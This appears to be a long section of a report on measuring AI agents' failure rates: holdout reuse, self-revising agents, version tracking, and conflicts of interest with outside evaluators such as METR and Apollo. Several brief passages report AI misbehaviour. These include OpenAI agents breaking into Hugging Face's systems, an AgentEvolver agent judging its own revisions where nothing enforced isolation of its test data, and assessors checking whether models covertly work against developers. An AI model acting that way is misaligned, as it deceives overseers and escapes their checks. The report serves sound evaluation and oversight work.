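Suppose the office turns all 36 of last month's failures into tests, which programmers call regression tests, and the new version passes every one. That is good evidence that the known failures have not come back, but, like Wu's audits, it doesn't estimate how often new ones occur. Even if the 36 tests were a random sample of the office's work, passing all of them would only put the failure rate below about 8%.

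Even if all 1,000 requests from the month succeeded on replay, giving an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, the fixes might not work on new requests, because the developer had already seen the old ones. For example, the developer could pass Hall's test by renaming Scan_0412.pdf to Hall_signed.pdf or by checking every contract for a signature, but only the second fix would help the other customers. To tell the two fixes apart, the office needs requests that the developer hasn't seen.

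AI agents that learn from their own failures often produce narrow fixes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods with ten models in four environments, including a simulated household and an online shop (*Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*). The agents could often complete some of the tasks they had failed, but they rarely improved on new tasks and sometimes got worse. In a further test, the researchers kept only the lessons that a manual check had confirmed were correct. In four of five setups, the agents still did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons, because the lessons were too closely tied to the original task. The agents had to work out for themselves why they had failed, so a human developer who reads the complaints may do better.

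A change can seem to fix failures that would have disappeared on a rerun anyway. Agent B from the first section fails one task in ten at random, so 1,000 tasks produce about 100 failures. If the developer changes nothing and runs those 100 tasks again, about 90 will succeed. Even a trivial change made before the rerun would therefore seem to have repaired 90% of the failures. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. To allow for it, the operator should rerun the old version on the same tasks and compare the new version with that rerun.

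Tasks that a system already handled also need retesting after a change. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) examined sixteen agents after automated changes to the software around their models. Every agent could do some tasks it couldn't do before but could no longer do others. One agent's reliability rose by 5.2 percentage points even though it began failing ten tasks it had previously managed.

### The best of ten useless changes

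Chance can make a system appear to improve, even on tasks that the developer has never seen. Suppose an agent fails 5% of its tasks, and a developer tries ten changes that have no effect. The operator scores each changed version on a different set of 1,000 tasks. The average version fails 50 times, but the counts typically vary by about 7 in either direction. The version with the fewest failures will have about 40, so it appears to fail 4% of the time. The operator adopts that version and announces that failures have fallen by a fifth, but it will fail about 50 of the next 1,000 tasks.

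The smaller the test, the bigger the false improvement:

| Tasks per version | Average failure rate of the best of ten | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 4.0% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 4.7% | 5% |

Trying more changes also increases this bias. With the best of 100 useless changes, the system would appear to fail on about 3.4% of 1,000 tasks, and an agent that edits its own instructions can try 100 changes overnight.

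A significance test doesn't solve the problem if the operator applies it to each change separately. At the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one of ten useless changes passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Testing each change at the 0.5% level brings this back to about 5%, but only if the operator has counted every change, including the ones the developer gave up on.

### Choosing and scoring on the same tasks

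In machine learning, a holdout set is a collection of examples kept back to score a finished model. The first score is fair. If developers use that score to decide what to change and then score the new version on the same examples, they gradually fit the system to the holdout set.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with random data. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no method could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. A simulated analyst picked 500 measurements that seemed related to the label in both sets and combined them into a predictor. The predictor was right over 63% of the time on the holdout set and about 50% of the time on fresh data.

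Their remedy is a program that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. If a result on the training data roughly matches the result on the holdout set, the program only confirms the match. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added, and it stops answering after a set number of mismatches. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), which deals with medical software, where labelled data are scarce, treats the approval of each update as one of a series of statistical tests and limits the chance of approving any unacceptable update. An office agent's operator can usually test on new requests instead, which is easier because they arrive every day.

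Self-improving systems repeat the choice many times. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the program scored four rewrites on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used. With 16 questions in the fixed set, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on the unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In one group of 16-question runs, where the task was to sort bank customers' queries by topic, the score on the fixed set rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the unused questions fell slightly.

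Using the same data to improve a system and to score it can inflate the score without making the system much worse. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026), an agent that chose its changes and scored itself on the same household tasks reached 100% on them but only 66.7% on new ones. An agent that used separate tasks to choose its changes reached 67.3% on the new tasks, so the reuse did little harm to the first agent, even though its score was 33 points higher than its result on new tasks.

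Hu and Tang partly fixed this problem by scoring the first and latest instructions on just 64 questions that the loop had never used. This removed the average bias from the reported gain, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. Measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions. They tested only instructions for short tasks, so the numbers may differ for agents.

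### AskALCF: separate cases for repair and scoring

*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions from users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. A second program reads the logs and assigns each failed answer to a cause, such as a missing help page or a failed search. The researchers wanted this program to agree with human experts more often. Their results therefore concern the quality of the diagnosis and don't include a failure rate for the assistant.

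In the pilot, one author reviewed 97 answers, and the program agreed with the author on 53. The team repaired the program using the same 97 cases, and agreement rose to 77. Jiang and colleagues don't treat the higher figure as evidence of how the program would do on other cases, because those 97 had shaped its rules and thresholds.

For the formal test, the team took 150 answers from other sessions. Three scientists labelled them, and a fourth settled disagreements. The team put 98 answers in a training set and 52 in an evaluation set, and never split a session between the two. For each proposed change, a reviewer named in advance the target cases that should improve and the control cases that should stay the same. The team logged sixteen trials. Four were reference runs, and the other twelve tested changes, of which the team accepted three and rejected nine.

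| Cases | Agreement before | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, used for the repairs | 53 of 97 (55%) | 77 of 97 (79%) |
| Training set | 73 of 98 (74%) | 83 of 98 (85%) |
| Evaluation set | 35 of 52 (67%) | 40 of 52 (77%) |

The gain was 24 points in the pilot and about 10 in the formal test. The two aren't directly comparable, because the later program started from a better position, but the 10-point gain is much more believable. It is still uncertain because it comes from five cases. Even if the changes corrected five answers and spoiled none, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

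A small gain can easily arise by accident. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning altered the diagnosis of 9 of 171 answers in one reference run and 11 in another. Only two answers changed both times, so removing a few unstable cases wouldn't have solved the problem.

The separation also has gaps. Jiang and colleagues say they didn't use evaluation cases to choose changes, but they report reversing one revision after agreement on the evaluation set fell from 72% to 66%, which is a small use of that set for selection. Splitting by session doesn't keep similar questions apart, because users ask the same things repeatedly. In the full log of 1,229 sessions, one opening question appears 33 times. The labels are limited too, since about two thirds of the 150 answers had a label from only one expert.

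### AgentEvolver: a boundary that nothing enforced

*AgentEvolver* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that revises its own tools, instructions and working methods during a task, while the underlying language model stays the same. The agent proposes each revision and also judges whether to keep it. The system checks that the test runs the agent cites took place, but not whether the tests were any good.

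In one of six case studies, the agent searched for a share-trading strategy and produced 40 formal versions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the final evaluation data stayed isolated only if the agent followed a protocol, which nothing enforced. The chosen strategy earned about 30% but did not beat its benchmark on the measure set in advance. A leak would normally make a strategy look better, so this negative result is fairly believable, but a positive one would have been much harder to trust.

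In their larger test, on 731 programming problems, Zhang and colleagues hid the final grades from the agent. The agent solved 600 problems with self-revision and 578 without it. Because they didn't have the results for individual problems, nobody can tell how reliable the gain of 22 is. If self-revision led the agent to solve 22 problems it otherwise failed, and to fail none it otherwise solved, chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the agent gained 122 problems and lost 100, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in seven.

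They recommend using independent tests, recording failed attempts and freezing the system before the final evaluation. Once a result leads to another revision, they count it as development evidence, and the same rule should apply to production logs.

### Every update starts a new count

A material change to an agent's instructions, tools or memory starts a new version, with failures and exposure counted separately, even if the agent made the change itself. Pan and colleagues want operators to treat each self-update as a repair, with a recorded configuration, independent tests and a comparison of failures per unit of exposure before and after.

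Frequent updates make it hard to score each version. If the office agent revises itself every day, each version handles only about 33 of the month's 1,000 requests. A day without failures gives an upper bound of about 9% on that version's failure rate, and the count restarts with the next version. The month's overall failure rate of 3.6% still fairly describes what the office experienced across all versions. Using it to predict next month means assuming that future updates will be about as good as past ones, and one bad update could make that assumption false.

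The operator can still carry some evidence over. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that lists the components each piece of evidence depends on, such as the model, a tool or a set of permissions. After a change, staff use the register to decide whether to record the change, review the evidence or test again, depending on the size of the change. For example, if the office changes only the wording of the agent's confirmations, it can still use its old evidence about the mail server but not its old evidence about false confirmations.

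The old version's record can also support a claim about the new version's overall failure rate, but less strongly. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a cautious way to do this when engineers believe, but don't know, that the replacement is better. Suppose the office is 95% confident that the old agent fails on at most 0.1% of requests, and 80% confident that the new agent is no worse. Without other information, this guarantees only 75% confidence that the new agent meets the same limit (0.95 + 0.80 − 1). More evidence about the old agent cannot raise this guarantee above 80%.

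Studies of self-driving cars reach similar conclusions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that evidence gathered before a car's surroundings change is still useful afterward, but with diminishing returns. It leaves software updates to future work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example in which the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and engineers are 80% confident that the new one is safer. Even then, a very demanding safety claim would require a lot of new testing.

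Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a slow decline. If the office accepts any update that fails at most half a percentage point more often than its predecessor, ten updates could raise the failure rate from 3.6% to 8.6%. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this "bio-creep" and reports that it occurred regularly in simulations when the policy didn't limit errors. The operator should also compare every candidate with one fixed older version.

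All of this requires an accurate record of which version was running when. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reconstructed one for Zara, an agent that conducts job interviews, from its code repository. The firm deployed three relevant updates between late March and the end of August. On three other dates, the model's supplier launched products that didn't affect Zara, and the study uses these dates as placebos. If Zara's results also seemed to improve on a placebo date, an improvement after a real update would be weaker evidence that the update helped.

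### When the rate changes but the agent does not

Better detection can make a system look worse. In the AskALCF study, the original diagnostic program found a cause of failure in 924 of 2,174 answers, and the improved version found one in 1,295 of the same 2,174. The improved version also confirmed more answers as good, 570 instead of 350, because it left fewer undecided. The apparent failure rate depends on how one counts the undecided answers.

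| Undecided answers | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 42.5% | 59.6% |
| Leave out | 72.5% | 69.4% |
| Count as failures | 83.9% | 73.8% |

An operator could report a sharp rise, a small fall or a larger fall for an assistant that hadn't changed. (The rates are high partly because the program counts missing documentation and needless questions as failures, and nobody knows how accurate it is on the full log.)

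Weaker detection lowers the recorded failure rate, as with the grader that recognised fewer fabrications, and can hide a decline in reliability. If silent failures rise from 3% to 4% of requests while the share that the office detects falls from 80% to 40%, the recorded rate drops from 2.4% to 1.6%. A well-meant repair can cause this. If a developer stops the "file not found" errors by having the agent attach the closest match, some of the requests that used to produce errors will get the wrong file instead.

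A fair comparison again needs the same detector for both periods. *READY or Not* (2026) allows an operator to re-score old runs with a new grader only if the log contains everything that grader reads. The office's signature script needs the attachments, so the office can re-score last year's log only if it saved them. Otherwise, it would have to run both detectors side by side for a while or rerun the old tasks.

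A change in the work can have the same effect, especially if the agent chooses its own tasks. Commit's *3,000 Tasks, 6,773 Reflections, and the Same Mistake Six Times* is an agent's account of its own first 38 days. The agent had created 92.2% of its 3,083 tasks itself. It reported a success rate of 90% to 94% in most weeks, but the rate fell to 72% in one week after several ambitious tasks failed together. The rate then returned to 94%, which the agent attributed to going back to routine monitoring, not to learning. A chart of the weekly rates alone would have looked like a successful repair. This is one agent's report on itself, so it doesn't show how often other agents fail.

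### A procedure for keeping the two apart

1. Split the log by time and by user before anyone reads it. For example, developers could work from March's requests by 20 of the office's 30 employees. The scoring log would then be April's requests by the other 10, whose folders and phrasing the developers haven't seen. April's requests by the first 20 employees can provide a separate score for familiar users.
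2. Write down the failure definition, the unit of exposure and the size of the scoring sample before April begins, as OpenAI did with its registered forecasts.
3. Freeze the agent and the grader, including their models, instructions, tools and memory, and switch off self-updates. Check that the frozen version is the one in service. In one AgentEvolver case, the agent had revised a component's instructions, but the running component didn't use them.
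4. Score once, with a random audit of the apparent successes. If the result leads to another fix, April becomes part of the development log and the next score has to come from May.
5. Keep every failed attempt, including rejected changes, withdrawn versions and disappointing scores. Readers need to know whether the published version was the only candidate or the best of ten.

Ten employees send only about 333 requests a month, so a failure rate of 3.6% measured over one month would have a 95% interval from about 1.6% to 5.6%. The office could get a more precise figure by measuring for three months, but it would have to leave the agent unchanged throughout. If a serious fault appears during that time, the office should fix it immediately, end the count there and publish the failures up to that point. It should then start a new count for the repaired agent.

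## Conflicts of interest and checks by outsiders

The precautions described so far work only if the operator takes them, and the operator usually has a stake in the result. The company that supplies the office agent wants the office to renew its contract, so it would like to publish a low failure rate, and it can get one from an accurate log without saying anything false.

### One log, six favourable figures

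The office agent failed on 36 of 1,000 requests in a month, or 3.6%. The table shows what the supplier can do with that record through six choices it controls.

| Choice | What the supplier does | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Counts only runs that raised an error | 0.8% |
| Period | Starts the count when version 2.4 arrives | 2.0% |
| Exclusions | Leaves out 100 requests that involved badly named folders, which caused 15 failures | 2.3% |
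| Grader | Uses the agent's own model, which recognises half of the failures | 1.8% |
| Comparison group | Compares the agent with new temps, who get 6% of jobs wrong, and not with experienced staff, who get 2% wrong | "40% fewer mistakes than people" |
| Publication | Publishes the best result from ten customers whose true rates are all 3.6% | about 2.7% |

If the supplier both counts only version 2.4 and has the agent's own model grade the runs, the rate drops to about 1%.

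Some of these choices are correct for some purposes. For example, an honest operator who wants to predict next month's failures should also start the count at version 2.4. A favourable choice therefore does not prove bad faith. Readers need to know whether the supplier made the choice before seeing the counts, and what figures the other choices would have given.

### Attachment to a system

People can favour a result without earning anything from it. Someone who has spent a year building an assistant wants it to work, and may judge an ambiguous run too generously. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) analysed 21 medical trials in which two groups of assessors judged the same patients, and only one group knew who had received which treatment. On average, the assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's benefit by 36%, measured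 as an odds ratio. An operator can easily guard against this bias by hiding the version number from the people who grade the runs.

A further difficulty arises when an AI collaborator helps to build, judge and describe the same system, as Claude did for Wu. Claude has no financial stake of its own, but the company that makes it benefits when it looks useful. The more practical danger is that one mistaken idea about a fault can carry over from the code to the incident report, the classification and the conclusion without anyone who thinks differently reviewing it. Giving even one of those jobs to an outsider would help.

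Jarmak treats cases from systems that Jarmak operates as illustrations or local measurements, never as independent evidence, and they can't support a general recommendation by themselves. The comparison in which one coding agent's lead over another vanished on repetition came from Jarmak's own tool, so under this rule it illustrates a danger but doesn't show how common it is. Repeated accounts of one incident share an "independence key" and count once, so five blogs retelling Wu's story about the invented Hugging Face crisis would count as one incident.

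Such cases are still useful under this rule, because one well-documented silent failure is enough to refute a claim that silent failures can't happen. Jarmak's monograph also falls short of its own standard in one respect, which Jarmak discloses. Jarmak was the only person to grade the strength of the evidence, with automated checks. Jarmak had prepared a blinded sample of 20 practices for outside graders, but nobody had graded it yet.

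### Sponsored studies in medicine

The best evidence that conflicts of interest affect results comes from research on drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, combined 75 papers comparing studies by who paid for them. Manufacturer-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on whether the product worked (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies reported favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

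Sponsored studies didn't do worse on the usual checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and they did somewhat better on blinding. So a reader who looked only for sloppy methods would have missed the effect. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from bias, because manufacturers may sponsor trials of products that already look promising. They may also choose a weak rival treatment or leave poor results unpublished, which parallels the supplier's choices described above. Lundh and colleagues concluded that an industry bias exists beyond what standard checks detect. Their data support a general warning about sponsored studies, but not a correction that anyone could apply to a single study.

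The sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By Epic's own figures, it separated patients with sepsis from the rest with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

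Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Tuning the threshold would change the number of alerts but not the AUROC. Michigan's different patients and different definition of sepsis are stronger explanations for the gap in AUROC. Together with Epic's conflict of interest, the gap has at least three causes, and nobody can say how much of it came from the conflict of interest.

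The period evaluated also affects the result a great deal. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.87 when they used the model's scores from the whole hospital stay. It was 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and close to chance when they used only scores from before doctors ordered a blood culture. The first figure is accurate, but it includes scores from after doctors had ordered the test, when a warning is less useful to them.

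### Developers' and outsiders' figures for AI models

When a developer and an outsider report different scores for an AI model, the difference can also have a mixture of causes. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI, which created the test, measured the released o3 at about 10%. OpenAI had chosen to headline its higher score, but its first chart also contained a lower one, close to Epoch's, for a run with less computing effort. The released model was also a different version from the one OpenAI had tested, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath, which is a conflict of interest, but we can't conclude from the two scores that the payment made any difference.

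The same month, Meta advertised second place on Chatbot Arena for an "experimental chat version" of its Llama 4 Maverick model. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. Picking the best of 27 variants raises the score by chance alone, but the gap here was probably mainly due to Meta tuning the advertised variant for conversation.

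In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI was making its own research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private data. The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but "about 2" would have been more informative. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

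In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company has a reason to say it is below its own threshold. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and investors might have liked a higher figure. According to the private report, its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which is an innocent reason for caution. The comparison shows that the public wording left something out, but it doesn't show why.

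The choice of measure can make an even bigger difference. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the strongest internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. METR estimated a factor of about two for the pace of progress. Both could be right, because the first figure is a personal impression of output and the second concerns how quickly the models improve, so a company could truthfully quote whichever suited it.

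Outsiders also make mistakes, some of which make the developer's system look worse than it is. Kirgis and colleagues list a scoring bug in one set of METR's tests that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%, and an overly strict grader elsewhere that understated Claude Opus 4.5's by 17%. When an outside figure is lower than the developer's, the outside figure may therefore be the wrong one.

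### What only the operator can supply

An operator's own evidence is still often the best available. Only OpenAI could replay 1.3 million private conversations, and public chats were a poor substitute for work with tools. The operator can also examine the computer itself, which is how Wu found the failed backups.

Disclosures are more believable when they go against the operator's interest, as with Anthropic's postmortems and the corrections that weakened Williams and colleagues' results.

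An operator's admission of faults in its own system is good evidence of those faults, but weaker evidence that there are no others. The operator still chooses which faults to write about, and admitting a small one can make readers more willing to believe a larger claim.

### Waymo's crash comparison

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published one of the largest safety records of any AI system. In its 2026 analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo built the cars, counted the miles and chose the comparison, so readers have reason to check the source of each part.

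| Part of the calculation | Source |
|---|---|
| Waymo's crashes | Reports that a federal regulator requires and publishes, but Waymo writes |
| Waymo's miles, and where it drove them | Waymo's own records |
| Human crashes | Police records |
| Human miles | Public estimates of traffic |
| Adjustments for location and unreported crashes | Waymo's analysts, using public research |

The required reports are stronger evidence than a voluntary log because a company that leaves something out risks a penalty, but they aren't proof. In October 2023, a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the regulator omitted the dragging, and the regulator later fined the company $1.5 million.

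The adjustment for unreported crashes favours Waymo. Many drivers never call the police after a minor injury, and the regulator estimates that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo raises the human crash rate to allow for this. The correction is reasonable, since Waymo has to report its own minor crashes, but without it the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo's count also includes crashes in which another driver hit its car, which works against the company.

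The advantage is too big for ordinary bias to explain. If Waymo overstated its miles by 10%, the reduction in injury crashes would be 80%. If it reported only half of its injury crashes, the reduction would be 64%. With both errors and no adjustment for unreported human crashes, Waymo would still have about 42% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Missing reports alone could erase the advantage only if Waymo had left out more than four in five of its injury crashes, and police, passengers and injured people would have noticed.

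The comparison group covers all drivers on the same roads, including drunk and distracted ones and many in older cars. That is the right group for estimating what would happen if Waymo's cars replaced average traffic, but not for comparing a Waymo with a sober driver in a new car. The record is also weak evidence about deaths. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, said of earlier versions of the analysis that fewer minor crashes don't prove fewer deaths. At the average American rate, human drivers would have about three fatal crashes in 270 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison.

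The insurer Swiss Re, with Waymo staff as co-authors, studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than in its human baseline. Insurance claims are recorded separately from crash reports, so the agreement between them adds support, but the shared authorship means the study isn't fully independent. Waymo also publishes its crash list and mileage by city. Anyone can match the crashes against the regulator's files, but the mileage is the main figure outsiders have to take on trust.

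### Registration, open data and outside graders

Registration means publishing the definition, sample and analysis before anyone knows the result. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. The drop is large, though other things changed over those years, so registration may not explain all of it. Because the government funded these trials, the results suggest that researchers can find what they hope for without a manufacturer's involvement.

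Unlike a new trial, a study of logs may use data that already exist, so an operator could read April's log in May and then register its plan. To prevent this, the operator has to register the plan before the logged work starts, and a public service has to date the registration. Even then, registration does nothing about failures that the log never recorded.

Open data and code let outsiders check the arithmetic and try other definitions. SWE-bench and other prominent agent leaderboards have begun to release logs along with scores. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of an airline customer-service benchmark and found errors and ambiguities in its tasks. These flaws, which no one could have found from the score alone, had caused the benchmark to understate by nearly 50% how often agents could solve the same task five times in a row.

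Most production logs contain private material, so the office can't publish its own. It could instead publish one line per request, with the date, version, kind of task, any error or correction, the verdict and the reason for any exclusion. A reader could then recalculate the rate with a different definition, period or set of exclusions, but would still have to trust the verdicts.

Outside graders address the supplier's conflict of interest. The supplier gives them a random sample of runs, including attachments, but not its own verdicts. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a version of this by running their internal safety tests on each other's released models. A competitor has little reason to be lenient, though it may have a reason to be harsh. Neither company examined the other's production logs.

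A permanent body could do the same work for everyone. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that AI companies hand their private tests to third parties, which would run them and publish the results. Its precedent is Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars since 1997. Manufacturers take part voluntarily because good ratings help to sell cars. A crash test is easier to standardise than a month of office work, so to measure reliability the outside body would probably also have to sample each operator's logs.

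### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can look at records the company would never publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR staff had begun to receive such access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six people have company computers, office space and tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague.

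CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as exceptions to METR's access. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs approval before it publishes.

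For measuring failure rates, the most important limit on this access is that it excludes customer data, so METR couldn't read customers' conversations to find out how often Claude fails them. METR could still use the access to audit the logs of Anthropic's own research agents, including the records behind the estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research.

METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, which began before this arrangement, shows how much redaction can remove. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and describe what was missing. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He defended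 them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may well be right, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot check.

Outside review can still change what a company publishes. METR found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the text. METR then published both its original review and an updated one, so readers can compare them.

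OpenAI followed on November 16, announcing four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms of the other three assessors.

| Assessor | Subject | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice; six people for four months | Conversations mainly with pre-approved staff | Redaction of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
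| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks from early December | OpenAI approves the team and decides on each request for access | Redaction of non-public material; nothing about models in internal use only |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run; a wider study of monitoring still needs agreement | OpenAI's general rules on redaction and delay |
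| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", without further detail | Goodfire will publish findings, but mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. It will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

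OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. A delay protects users if the finding is a security flaw, but a delayed failure rate may describe a version nobody uses any more, and the company may truthfully reply that it has fixed the problem.

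OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics argue that these terms fall well short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

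Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The objection is sound despite this interest, because a company that selects the people, records and interviews can influence a report without editing it.

Evaluators that want to work with a company again also have a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies, but they give it access and free use of their models.

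Access is also of little use without enough time to review the material. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. They spent six days on site and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. An outsider who relies on a model to read the logs has to check the model's judgements, just as an operator would. A few days with a well-drawn random sample might be more useful for estimating a failure rate than months of access to everything.

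### Legal duties to log and report

The EU AI Act gives authorities some of the access that outsiders otherwise have to negotiate. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under a July 2026 amendment, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act start on December 2, 2027. The rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028.

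- **Logging.** Both the provider, which develops or sells the system, and the organisation that uses it must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.
- **Monitoring after sale.** The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan.
- **Incident reports.** The provider must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights.

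Since August 2025, separate rules have required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

None of these duties requires anyone to publish a failure rate. Incident reports don't include the total number of tasks needed to calculate one, and they miss any failure that the provider never notices. Six months of logs may not be enough to check a figure from last year. An office agent that sends contracts probably isn't high-risk, so the office would have to secure its rights to logs and audits in its contract with the supplier.

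### What a published figure should state

- The failure definition, and the rate under at least one other reasonable definition.
- The number of failures and the amount of work, with the unit and an interval that allows for related failures.
- The system version, the dates, the conditions and the mix of tasks.
- Every exclusion, including requests handed back, runs that people took over and missing logs.
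- How many apparent successes somebody audited, and how many turned out to be failures.
- Who or what graded the runs, and how often that grader was wrong on independently labelled cases.
- The comparison group, if there is one, and why it is a fair match.
- When the operator fixed the plan, and how many versions, periods and analyses it tried.
- Who built, paid for, graded and wrote up the evaluation, including any AI model that took part.
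- What outsiders could see, what the operator withheld or redacted, and how long it delayed publication.
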